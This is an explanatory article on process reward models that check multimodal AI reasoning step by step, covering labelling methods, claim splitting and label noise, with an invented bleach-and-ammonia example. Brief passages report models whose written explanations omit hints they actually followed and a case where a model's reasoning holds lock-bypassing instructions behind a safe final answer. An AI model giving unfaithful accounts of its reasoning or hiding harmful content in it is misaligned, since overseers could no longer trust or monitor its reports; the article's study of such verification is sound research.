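# Checking the reasoning of multimodal AI models step by step

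## What a step-by-step verifier checks

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, and sometimes video or audio, along with text. When asked about a photograph, it usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, stating what the photo shows, what follows from that, and what to conclude. This written reasoning is called a chain of reasoning, or chain, and each step in it is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Step-by-step verification scores each step rather than only the final answer.

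The policy model writes the chain, and the verifier scores it. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a "policy" is whatever picks the next action. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to written reasoning by treating each step as an action, so the policy takes in the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. The verifier can be a model trained to score steps, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, or a set of rules. It reads what the policy model wrote, which may not reflect how that model reached its answer. For instance, *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) found models following misleading hints that their explanations never mentioned.

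### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response, which in practice means judging whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. The two models need different training labels. A program can label outcomes by comparing each final answer with an answer key. Labelling steps takes far more work, because it means judging whether each line of working is correct. As Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an outcome label on a failed solution shows only that it contains at least one mistake, while step labels show where the mistake is.

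Whether step labels also lead to more right answers seems to depend on the problems. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found almost no difference on grade-school word problems. Models that learned to imitate human worked solutions got 22.3% of answers wrong, and models that learned only from whether the final answer was right got 23.5% wrong. But among chains that ended in the right answer, the best model trained directly on final answers still had a wrong step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are noisy. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both human raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 22.8% if only one has to think so.

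Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder mathematics and got a clearer result. A policy model wrote many solutions to each problem, and they kept the one the verifier scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's choice and 61.3% for the most common answer. The two verifiers were trained on different data, so the gap may not come entirely from the type of verifier, but the process model also did better in a smaller experiment that held the data fixed.

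In 2022, Uesato and colleagues collected just under 10,000 human step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human judgements covering 75,000 solutions to text-only mathematics problems. Later that year, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human annotators with an automatic method. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the number of right answers gives an estimate of the step's quality, now called a Monte Carlo label. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the choice between human and automatic labels as a trade-off between fidelity and scale. Large multimodal datasets arrived in 2025. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) introduced about 1.1 million step-labelled solutions to visual mathematics problems, with separate procedures for producing logical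 errors and misread images. That paper and Wang, Gao and colleagues' *VisualPRM* (2025) both present their datasets as the first of their kind. *MM-PRM* (2025) extracted more than 700,000 step labels from only 10,000 school problems.

### Two bottles and three questions

Take an invented case. A user photographs two bottles of cleaning product and asks whether it is safe to combine them. The left-hand bottle is bleach. The right-hand bottle is a glass cleaner, and its label lists ammonia. Bleach and ammonia react to give off chloramine, a toxic gas, so the right answer is no. The policy model writes:

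1. The bottle on the left is bleach.
2. The bottle on the right is a glass cleaner without ammonia.
3. These two products are compatible.
4. The user should mix them.

The model reads one label correctly in step 1, but in step 2 it misreads the other and misses the ammonia. It then states compatibility as a fact in step 3 and gives advice based on it in step 4.

A verifier can check each of these lines for evidence, continuity and risk. For evidence, it checks whether the image, the text the user supplied or an outside source supports the line. For continuity, it checks whether the line follows from the earlier steps without a gap, a contradiction or circular reasoning. For risk, it checks whether the line contains harmful content or moves the chain toward a harmful answer.

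| Step | Evidence | Continuity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left bottle is bleach | Supported by the label | Nothing earlier to follow from | None |
| 2. Right bottle has no ammonia | Contradicted by the label | Draws on the photo, not on step 1 | Harmless wording, but it hides the hazard |
| 3. The products are compatible | Contradicted by any chemical safety guide | Gap: lacking ammonia does not make a product safe with bleach | Moves toward harm |
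| 4. Mix them | No new claim about the photo | Follows from step 3 | Dangerous |

Step 4 draws a reasonable inference from a false premise. If the two products were compatible and the user wanted to combine them, telling the user to go ahead would be fine. A verifier that checked only continuity would therefore pass step 4, the most dangerous sentence in the chain. A verifier that checked only visual claims would catch step 2 but might pass step 4, which doesn't describe anything in the picture. The risk check does catch step 4, but on its own it doesn't show that the error began with a misread label.

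Judging whether a step is risky sometimes requires the picture too. In step 2, the phrase "a glass cleaner without ammonia" would be harmless for most bottles, and it is hazardous here only because of what is printed on this one.

The policy model might notice its own mistake, since the photo stays available to it throughout. To test how often this happens, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted one false statement about an image at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and scored each only on questions it could answer correctly without interference. On everyday photographs, the models gave the answer implied by the false statement 46% of the time and recovered the right one about half the time. With an empty opening sentence in place of the false statement, accuracy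 was 94%. When the researchers replaced the photo with a written description containing the same fact, recovery rose to 86%. Models adopted the false claim less often with charts (20%) and printed mathematics (14%). The researchers wrote the false statements themselves, so the results may differ for mistakes a model makes on its own. Still, they make it believable that a misread label in step 2 would survive to step 4.

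Research on text-only reasoning already treats most of these questions as separate. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria in use into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it is true to the information given, which is the evidence question. It is valid if it contains no error of inference, and coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. Both of these fall under continuity. A step has utility if it helps in reaching the correct answer. One sentence can fail more than one criterion. "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question gives the date as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. The scheme grew out of mathematics, logic and factual questions, and does not include harm. Work on verifying risk comes mostly from people building safety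 filters.

In practice, a verifier can be good at answering one of these questions and poor at another. In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) picked two steps from each of 100 visual problems, a calculation and a statement about how things in the picture relate. They wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each step and had VisualPRM score them all. It scored the correct version higher in 95% of the calculation pairs but only 64% of the visual pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. In one geometry problem, changing a correct result of 10 to 11 lowered the step's score from 0.818 to 0.037. Calling a side of the triangle "opposite" the marked angle when it was adjacent raised that step's score from 0.924 to 0.963. The sample is small, and the researchers were arguing for a competing verifier, but neither is likely to explain a gap of 31 points.

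A single "correct" or "incorrect" label hides all this, and published labelling schemes differ in how they treat a step like step 4. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as incorrect, so steps 2, 3 and 4 would all fail. Lightman and colleagues stopped supervising at the first error, which would leave step 4 without a label. Gui and colleagues check each operation against the values the chain has already asserted, so a sound step built on a false premise may count as correct, and they record separately where the error came in. All three conventions are valid, but they measure different things, so a score means little unless the reader knows which convention was used.

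### Why a right answer does not settle the matter

Suppose the last step had read, "As a general precaution, the user should never mix cleaning products." An outcome score would give this answer full marks because the advice is good and harmless. But steps 2 and 3 would still be false, and a user who read them may come away believing that these two products are compatible.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) describes a real case in which a model was shown a picture of three game consoles and asked which was smallest. It correctly picked the middle one but described it as larger than the others. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) found both right answers that followed descriptions the image did not support and wrong answers that followed accurate descriptions and then a logical error. As *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and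 colleagues, 2026) notes, an answer-level score does not distinguish a lucky guess from correct reasoning, or show whether a failure began with reading the picture or with the inference.

How often a correct answer rests on invalid reasoning depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. Figures on multimodal models need more careful reading. Barrios and Jin ranked 20 of them by answer accuracy and by how well their steps overlapped with a reference list, and the two rankings differed. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 58%, but a step score of 0.612, while the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 0.773 on steps with slightly lower accuracy. Over 92% of GPT-5's steps matched something on the list, and it lost marks because it covered less than half of the list. This suggests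 that GPT-5 left steps out more than it wrote false ones, and a verifier would treat those two problems very differently.

When the final answer is right, a bad step may not matter for a one-off quiz question, but it does matter if anything other than the answer gets used. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a student needs the correct steps. They add that wrong working is easy to filter out when it leads to a wrong answer but much harder when it leads to a right one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds the examples of debugging and of software agents that call other tools, where one incorrect intermediate step can spoil what happens next even if the final answer is correct.

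Checking the steps also matters for safety, because the reasoning may contain harmful material even when the final answer does not. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a picture of a locked electrical distribution box. Its reasoning contains detailed instructions for getting past the lock, but its final answer recommends calling a professional. A safety filter that reads only the question and the answer tends to let this through. A filter that reads the reasoning without the image cannot reliably identify the box as restricted utility equipment, so the filter needs both.

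An output check cannot locate where the reasoning became unsafe, even when the final output is plainly unsafe. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that some models' safety constraints weaken gradually over a chain of reasoning, while other models switch abruptly to harmful planning, and argues that the two patterns need different remedies. In the bottle case, the reasoning becomes unsafe at step 2, two lines before anything in the text looks dangerous.

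## Splitting a chain into claims that can be checked

Before a verifier can score steps, its builder has to decide where each one begins and ends, because the policy model's running text rarely marks the boundaries. *PDCR* (2026) describes three ways to divide the text. A builder can train the model to write markers such as "Step 1:", start a new step where the model's confidence in its next word changes, or cut at every line break or full stop. Most builders choose the last method, which takes no extra effort and works on any model's output, but it can split a thought across two steps. Zheng and colleagues warn that a verifier may then mark down sound reasoning because half of it is in another step.

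### Steps, sentences and claims

Splitting a chain into larger units reduces the compute needed to label it. When Wang and colleagues built the training data for VisualPRM, they based each step's Monte Carlo label on 16 continuations. They allowed at most 12 steps per solution and merged longer solutions evenly, so no solution needed more than 192 continuations. Labeling every sentence of a 24-sentence solution separately would take 384. But after merging, two sentences share one label. If the first misreads a diagram and the second does its arithmetic correctly, the label doesn't show which one was wrong, and a verifier trained on such labels may learn to accept the misreading. Probably few of their solutions reached the limit, since the average had 5.6 steps, but those steps averaged 22.6 words, which is long enough to contain several assertions.

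Splitting a chain at sentences instead of paragraphs produces more units, and more of them contain only one kind of thinking, such as deriving a result or organising information. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared the two methods on 100 chains, labelling each unit with the kind of thinking it contained. Splitting at sentences raised the number of units per chain from 111.7 to 182.3, so annotation cost 1.63 times as much. The share of units with only one kind of thinking rose from 73.2% to 89.0%. The researchers decided this wasn't worth the money and kept paragraphs. A builder whose judge model reads one unit per call faces the same increase in calls.

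A sentence can still contain both true and false claims, where a claim is an assertion that can be true or false on its own. Step 2 of the bottle chain, "The bottle on the right is a glass cleaner without ammonia", makes two claims. The bottle is a glass cleaner, but it contains ammonia. Checking the claims separately takes three calls, one to split the sentence and one for each claim, while a sentence-level verifier would make one.

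### Why judging the whole chain misses errors

The option that takes the least compute is to show a judge model the entire chain and ask for the first mistake. Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Graph of Verification* (AAAI 2026) on a task whose length they could control. They took a row of four-digit numbers, added each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and continued until one number was left. In half the cases, a program changed one digit in one of the sums. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of the rate at which the judge accepts sound chains and the rate at which it finds the first error in faulty ones.

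Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, scored 99.6 when it read a whole chain with two starting numbers and one addition. With eight starting numbers and 28 additions, its score fell to 49.5. When it saw one addition at a time, along with the two numbers being added, it scored 98.1, but this took up to 28 calls. The whole-chain prompt had also told the model to examine every equation, and its output looked as if it had done so.

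Ordinary prose is harder to divide into claims. For written solutions to mathematics problems, Fang and colleagues used paragraphs as units and gave the judge model all the paragraphs it had already passed. On olympiad problems, this raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B from 35.9, when it read solutions whole, to 65.2. It found the first error in 55.0% of faulty solutions, up from 22.4%, but passed fewer sound solutions, 79.9% instead of 90.0%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of sound solutions passed fell further, from 90.0% to 64.6%.

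Splitting a chain into finer units catches more errors, but it also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 3% of sound units, its mistakes are independent, and one objection fails the chain. A sound chain then passes 74% of the time if it has 10 units, but only 40% of the time if it has 30.

The amount of context the judge sees also matters. A rival method, PARC, first has a model pick the few premises each step needs, then shows the judge only those. On harder mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-32B, PARC scored 66.5, better than judging the whole chain at once (49.4) but worse than judging paragraphs with full context (72.7). Fang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the premise-picking, which they consider unreliable in ordinary prose. They took PARC's figures from its authors' public rebuttal and did not rerun the method, so the comparison is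 loose.

### What splitting can lose

All of these tests used text. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) used images and found that judging claims in isolation introduced more errors than it corrected. The models had to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one version, a model split the sentence into claims and judged each one separately. The sentence was then labelled contradicted if any claim was contradicted, and supported only if every claim was supported. Compared with judging the whole sentence at once, this corrected 468 wrong answers but made 644 correct answers wrong, out of 17,901 cases.

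Splitting a sentence can lose the connection between its claims. If "A person is walking their dog while skating" is split into "A person is walking a dog" and "A person is skating", a photo of two different people can satisfy both. When the judge received all the claims together, as parts of one sentence, accuracy was 75.7%, only slightly above the 75.4% for the undivided sentence. But 64% of the test sentences held only one claim, and the steps of a reasoning chain are probably denser. I think a judge should receive each claim with the sentence it came from.

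The splitter can make mistakes too, and later checks can't catch a claim it drops. *OmniHallu* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's splitting with human splitting on 300 samples and found that the model's claims covered 92% of the human ones on average. Vethiappan and colleagues found nothing missing in 96 of 100 sentences, though one author did all the checking. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the closest match to human-written claims by working one sentence at a time and replacing pronouns with names before splitting.

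Splitting prompts also differ in what they keep. The prompt in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) has the model extract anything that might be a claim, because an extra claim adds a call but an error in a missed claim may go unnoticed. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) leaves out opinions that can't be checked against an image, such as "a majestic sight", and removes hedges. Removing hedges makes claims easier to judge but changes what the policy model wrote. For example, "The bottle appears to be bleach" becomes "The bottle is bleach", and a verifier may then mark a reasonable guess as false.

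### Sorting claims by the evidence they need

Once the claims are separate, each has to go to a check that can settle it. The evidence may lie in the image, in the text the user supplied, in outside knowledge, or in earlier steps. The bottle chain splits like this:

| Step | Claim | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The left-hand bottle is bleach | Image | True |
| 2 | The right-hand bottle is a glass cleaner | Image | True |
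| 2 | The glass cleaner on the right contains no ammonia | Image | False |
| 3 | The bleach and the glass cleaner are compatible | Outside knowledge, and inference from steps 1 and 2 | False, and does not follow |
| 4 | The user should mix the bleach and the glass cleaner | Inference from step 3 | Follows from a false premise |

None of the claims here depends on the user's text, but a claim such as "The user asked about two products" would. Step 3 needs two checks because it states a chemical fact and presents it as a conclusion. A splitter that follows the usual instruction to add nothing will not list the unstated premise behind that conclusion, so the continuity check has to detect that the premise is missing.

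Sending a claim to the wrong check can produce a wrong score even if the check works as designed. The logic judge in *VERDICT* (2026), for example, must mark down any step that needs an outside fact, so it would penalise a true statement about chemistry. Sorting claims can be as simple as asking a yes-or-no question. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) asks a model whether the image is needed to verify a claim or clarify the text evidence.

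*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) builds sorting into a full pipeline. A vision-language model writes a chain, and a small classifier predicts which steps need the image. For each of those steps, an object detector finds the relevant region and a model, given a second prompt, describes what the region shows. The original model then answers the question given the chain and these descriptions.

On a test of everyday scenes that requires both the right answer and the right justification, Qwen-2.5VL-7B scored 32.6% without a chain, 39.2% with a plain chain and 41.0% with CoRGI. Writing a chain therefore accounts for 6.6 points of the 8.4-point gain the paper reports, and checking it accounts for the other 1.8. Removing the classifier, so that every step went to the image check, lowered accuracy at choosing the answer from 63.3% to 61.4%, about the same as the plain chain's 61.3%. The score for getting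 both the answer and the justification right fell by only 0.1 points. These figures count right answers, so they don't measure how many false steps the system caught. CoRGI also doesn't revise the chain.

Identifying which sentences describe something observable may matter more than splitting them into claims. Wan and colleagues studied answers about videos in which the model must cite the moment that supports each observation. On 80 answers, the correlation with human scores was 0.35 for a judge scoring the whole answer, 0.58 for a judge scoring sentences, and 0.86 for a pipeline that identified the observable sentences and then split them into claims. The pipeline's biggest improvement over sentence scoring was in measuring whether observable sentences had citations at all (0.76 to 0.97), which depends on identifying those sentences. The improvement was smaller for measuring whether the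 citations supported the claims (0.50 to 0.59). The human scorers followed the same three-part procedure as the pipeline, which probably favours it.

Their best sorter reached 84.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on observable sentences and on the rest), so errors remain common. If the sorter mislabels a false visual claim as reasoning, the claim is never checked against the image. Some steps need no check. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test verifiers, annotators marked 2,674 of 26,950 steps as neutral because they contained no reasoning or added no information.

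### Dividing reasoning into problems and plans

Claims can also differ in the job they do. *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the missing reasoning behind text logs of AI agents at work and uses a judge model to reject bad reconstructions. When the judge read free-form reasoning, it would accept a passage on one run and report invented facts in the same passage on another. The researchers then had a model extract every problem and every plan, each with the analysis offered for it. The judge checked these units one by one against the log, looking for unsupported facts, bad arithmetic and plans that presented a hoped-for result as already observed. If any unit failed, the whole passage was rejected.

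Zhu and colleagues tested the filters by training a small model on the reasoning that passed and running it three times on each of 50 computer-terminal tasks. The model succeeded in 31.3% of runs when trained with no filter, 30.6% with the free-form judge and 37.3% with the structured one. The structured filter's gain over no filter was about nine extra successes in 150 runs. That filter also tested whether the reasoning led to the recorded action, so the division into units may not explain the whole gain. They did not report a rate for the original disagreements or measure whether the judge became more consistent after the split.

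It might not become fully consistent, however. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, gave a reviewer model arguments laid out as graphs of claims and the links between them. The reviewer found nearly all the planted defects, but it also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input. Bąba recommends running exact checks first and using the model only for what they cannot decide. For example, a program can detect circular support and will give the same result every time.

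### Chains too vague to check

Suppose the policy model had written only, "Judging by the labels, these should be fine together." This names no product or ingredient, so a splitter has almost nothing to extract. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), an automatic checker could not verify 14.2% of steps on average. Abstract claims accounted for 42% of those, hidden objects for 31%, unclear references for 18% and complex relations for 9%. The researchers left such steps out of the score by default. This avoids penalizing a model when its view is blocked, but it also means that vague writing can keep a model's errors out of the score.

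One remedy is to score checkability itself. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, had judge models rate reasoning about charts for "process verifiability" on this scale:

| Score | What the reasoning looks like |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every step is separate, and every value and operation is explicit |
| 4 | One step omits a value or merges two operations, but a reader can still audit the chain |
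| 3 | Some steps give values and operations, while others are vague or bundle several actions |
| 2 | Most values and operations are implicit, so step-by-step checking fails |
| 1 | One block of text with no separable steps or intermediate values |

The instructions tell the judge to ignore fluency, length, confidence and whether the final answer is correct. With GPT-4o as judge, a small model prompted to reason step by step averaged 2.41. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the average to 3.12, and training with rewards for checkable reasoning raised it to 4.36. A second judge model gave similar scores.

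A high score means a reader could check the chain, but the chain may still be false. On the hardest of five chart sets, 34% of the numbers the reward-trained model cited matched nothing in the reference data table, even with a 5% tolerance. In one example, the fine-tuned model read 14% off a line where the chart showed 21%, then added tidy "verification" steps that confirmed the wrong value. The rubric helps decide whether a chain is worth sending to the other checks, but it cannot replace them.

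Asking for checkable reasoning can also make the answers worse. On a standard chart test, Sinha and colleagues found that before reward training, their model got 82.0% right when it answered directly, but 73.1% when the prompt required a chart type, a data table and numbered steps. Reward training raised accuracy to 84.6%. Wan and colleagues saw a similar drop on video questions. Making a model reason through program-like steps improved its citation score by 9.6 points on average but lowered its accuracy by 7.4.

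## Labelling steps and training a model to score them

Training a verifier requires many steps already marked right or wrong. Wang and colleagues produced about two million such steps without human annotators and used them to train VisualPRM, a process reward model with 8 billion parameters. Several later teams have trained on all or part of their dataset, VisualPRM400K, and much of the later work tries to correct its labels.

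### Finishing the solution 16 times

Every question in the dataset comes with an image and a known answer. Models from the open-weight InternVL2.5 family wrote four solutions to each question. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues then had a model finish each solution 16 times from each of its steps, of which there were at most 12. From these continuations they calculated the step's expected accuracy:

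expected accuracy of step *i* = (continuations from step *i* that reach the right answer) ÷ (continuations sampled from step *i*)

A step counts as correct if at least one of its 16 continuations succeeds. Labelling two million steps this way takes about 32 million continuations, but nobody has to read them.

One example from the dataset asks for the date mentioned in a scanned letter. The first step of the solution is only a statement that it will find the date in a few steps, with no claim about the letter. Only 1 of the 16 continuations from that step reached the right answer, compared with 9 of 16 from the step that gives the date on the page as "11/20". The last line gives 11/20 as the final answer and scores zero, presumably because the answer key contains something else. Expected accuracy therefore depends on the question's difficulty and the answer key, as well as on the step.

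### From labels to scores

Wang and colleagues turned each labelled solution into a conversation. The first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later turn adds one step. The model learns to reply to each turn with "+" if the step is correct or "-" if it is incorrect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or symbol), and the step's score is the probability of "+". A solution's score is the average of its step scores.

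Scoring is fast because the verifier doesn't generate any text. Wang and colleagues put a "+" where each reply would go and read all the probabilities in a single pass. They trained on every step, including those after the first error. On VisualProcessBench, their set of human-labelled steps, this gave a macro-F1 of 62.0, compared with 61.6 when they left out the steps after the first error. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets about 50.

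The labels described so far are value labels, which depend on the chance of success after a step. An advantage label depends on how the step changed that chance. The builder subtracts the previous step's expected accuracy from the current one's and labels the step "+" if the result is positive, "=" if it is zero and "-" if it is negative. The verifier trained on advantage labels did worse than the one trained on value labels, with a macro-F1 of 55.0, although advantage labels seem fairer because a sound step on a hard question should not lose credit for the difficulty.

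Wang and colleagues blame noise in the estimates, and a short calculation supports them. If a step leaves the chance of success at 50%, two batches of 16 continuations, one from before the step and one from after, will contain the same number of successes only 14% of the time. The step would therefore be marked as an improvement 43% of the time and as a setback just as often.

Value labels are less noisy, but they measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some researchers define a process reward model as an estimate of eventual success, while others define it as a measure of whether each step is correct. VisualPRM learns from value labels, but VisualProcessBench tests how well it identifies correct and incorrect steps.

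### How a wrong step gets a passing label

Step 2 of the bottle chain is the false claim that the glass cleaner contains no ammonia. Continuing from there, the model might reread the label and find the ammonia, or it might advise against mixing any cleaning products as a general precaution. Both endings give the right answer, and one such ending among 16 continuations would be enough for step 2 to be labelled correct. Gui and colleagues describe the same problem with a diagram in which an arrow points from A to B. A step can get the arrow's direction backwards, and later steps can still reach the right answer if they don't use the direction.

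If each continuation from a wrong step has probability *p* of reaching the right answer, at least one of 16 continuations reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. For *p* = 10%, this is 81%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing alone makes *p* 25%, and the wrong step passes with probability 99%. On a yes-or-no question such as the one about the bottles, it would almost always pass.

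About 10% of the steps in the VisualPRM400K training set are labelled wrong, while human annotators marked 28.5% of the steps in VisualProcessBench wrong. The training labels may miss many wrong steps, but the gap could also arise because the two datasets use different questions and solutions from different models. InternVL2.5 models wrote the training solutions, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ-72B wrote most of the benchmark solutions.

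When Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of requiring more than one success, the trained verifier got slightly worse. The last column of the table below shows their result, and the three before it are calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Successes needed out of 16 | Wrong step passes if *p* = 10% | Wrong step passes if *p* = 25% | Right step on a hard question passes if *p* = 20% | Macro-F1 of trained verifier |
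|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 99% | 97% | 62.0 |
| 2 | 49% | 94% | 86% | 61.0 |
| 3 | 21% | 80% | 65% | 60.7 |
| 5 | 2% | 37% | 20% | 60.2 |

(The paper gives the second threshold as 0.625, but its place in the list suggests 0.0625, or one in 16.)

Wang and colleagues don't explain the decline, noting only that it agrees with what the developers of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a text-only verifier, had found. The fourth column suggests that the reason may be that a stricter rule rejects more wrong steps but also rejects sound steps on questions the model usually gets wrong. In the letter example, requiring five successes would mark the first three steps as errors, although none of them makes a false claim. The differences in macro-F1 are small, so the safest conclusion is that raising the threshold doesn't help.

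### Throwing out doubtful labels

A builder can also leave out a doubtful step instead of labelling it as wrong. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which solutions are worth keeping. They used a later release of VisualPRM400K with 565,096 solutions and 3.17 million steps, of which only 3.57% were labelled as wrong. Training on a random quarter of the data gave results fairly close to those from training on all of it.

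They then compared three subsets of that size. The random quarter did worst. A quarter with the lowest expected accuracies did better, probably because 12.6% of its steps were labelled incorrect. A quarter chosen to favour solutions with both correct and incorrect steps did best. It had slightly fewer incorrect steps (11.0%), but its average expected accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the lowest-accuracy quarter, so fewer of its "correct" labels depended on one or two lucky endings.

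Their explanation uses a simplified mathematical model of training. Let *q* be the true probability that a step is correct. With clean labels, the average squared size of the training update is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest for steps that are equally likely to be right or wrong. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random, this becomes (1 − 4η)*q*(1 − *q*) + η. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, the first term disappears, so informative steps have no more effect on the model than uninformative ones. More data of the same quality does little to fix this.

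Li and colleagues turned the finding into a selection score that rises with how mixed a solution's labels are and with the average expected accuracy of its "correct" steps. Computing the score requires no new continuations. With InternVL2.5-8B as the base model, training on the highest-scoring 10% of solutions matched training on the full dataset and used 95.5% less compute. The saving applies only to training, because researchers still have to label every solution before selecting among them.

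*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects individual labels. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step. If it does, that continuation counts as a failure for the step. In the bottle chain, this check would catch an ending where the model rereads the bottle's label, but not one that advises against mixing cleaning products in general, because that ending never contradicts step 2.

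A third approach uses two models, one weak and one strong, to finish the solutions, and keeps a step only if both models' continuations give it the same label. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the makers of VisualPRM) uses this approach because either model alone can mislabel a step. In one example, a solution wrongly factorises 133 as 13 × 10 and goes on to solve for two whole numbers. The weak model continues from the mistake and gets a wrong answer. The strong model finds that the results are not whole numbers, tries other factors and gets the right answer, 205, so the false step is labelled "correct". A weak model, on the other hand, may fail even when every step so far is right, so a correct step can be labelled as wrong.

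On human-labelled solutions to 50 text problems, the weak model's labels were right 78.2% of the time and the strong model's 83.4%. When the two models agreed, their labels were right 94.1% of the time. The filter cannot remove errors that both models make, such as lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues dealt with lucky guesses separately by rewriting such questions as open-ended ones.

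They then trained a verifier on 5,000 filtered solutions and another on 300,000 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. When each verifier picked the best of eight answers, accuracy on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, was 75.2% with the small set and 75.5% with the large one. On a second test, accuracy was 46.4% with both. Compared with the large set, the small one took about 1/45 of the computing time to produce and 1/60 to train on.

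Filtering was only part of the reason for this efficiency. A verifier trained on 5,000 randomly chosen solutions reached 73.6% on MathVista, and selecting the solutions by agreement raised this to 74.8%. The 5,000 figure also excludes the roughly 600,000 responses from which the verifier learned to judge whole answers before training on steps. That earlier training added 0.7 points, and repeating examples that contained wrong steps added another 0.4.

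### Labels from people, judge models and inserted errors

Human labels are more affordable than their reputation suggests. For VisualProcessBench, Wang and colleagues employed 13 people for three days at about $37 per person per day, which came to roughly five cents a step. At the same rate, labelling two million steps would cost about $107,000 and take around 2,900 person-days. The annotators could skip questions they didn't understand, so harder material would probably cost more.

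For text-only mathematics, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifiers trained on labels from three sources. Human labels were best for finding errors, with the smallest dataset (264,000 examples). Labels from a judge model came second, and Monte Carlo labels came last despite having the most data. When the researchers labelled the same data with the judge model and the Monte Carlo method, the judge labels generalised better to hard problems, although the Monte Carlo labels did well on grade-school ones.

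Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested the same choice on questions with images. GPT-4.1 wrote about 290,000 usable solutions, each describing the image before reasoning about it. The researchers labelled the steps in two ways, using Monte Carlo estimates from 16 continuations and using a judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Verifiers trained on the judge's labels picked better answers overall than those trained on Monte Carlo labels with thresholds of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The two methods agreed on only about 20% of the incorrect samples. No human settled the disagreements, so the evidence for the judge comes from how well the trained verifiers worked.

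Of the steps the judge marked wrong, 86% were misreadings of the image and 14% were errors of reasoning. Abstract puzzles made of simple shapes supplied more than two thirds of the solutions, so photographs and documents may give a different ratio. Ong and colleagues also varied the training in several ways:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Left out the examples with misread images | Macro-F1 at spotting altered image descriptions fell from 70.3 to 33.3 for the 7-billion-parameter verifier, and from 66.8 to 33.3 for the 3-billion one |
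| Balanced solutions with and without errors | No consistent effect on answer accuracy |
| Used the smaller verifier | Macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench was 61.9, compared with 58.6 for the larger one, and answer accuracy was similar |
| Scored each solution as a whole instead of averaging its step scores | Answer accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points |
| Picked the best next step as the solution was being written | Worst of the three ways to use the verifier, and on some puzzles worse than having none |

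The 33.3 in the first row is what a verifier would get by calling every description correct when half are wrong. A verifier trained without any misread images labelled as errors apparently doesn't learn to detect such errors. Leaving out these examples lowers average answer accuracy less when the policy model reads images accurately. Accuracy fell from 53.4% to 51.1% with a 7-billion-parameter policy model and the smaller verifier, and from 63.3% to 62.6% with a 32-billion-parameter policy model.

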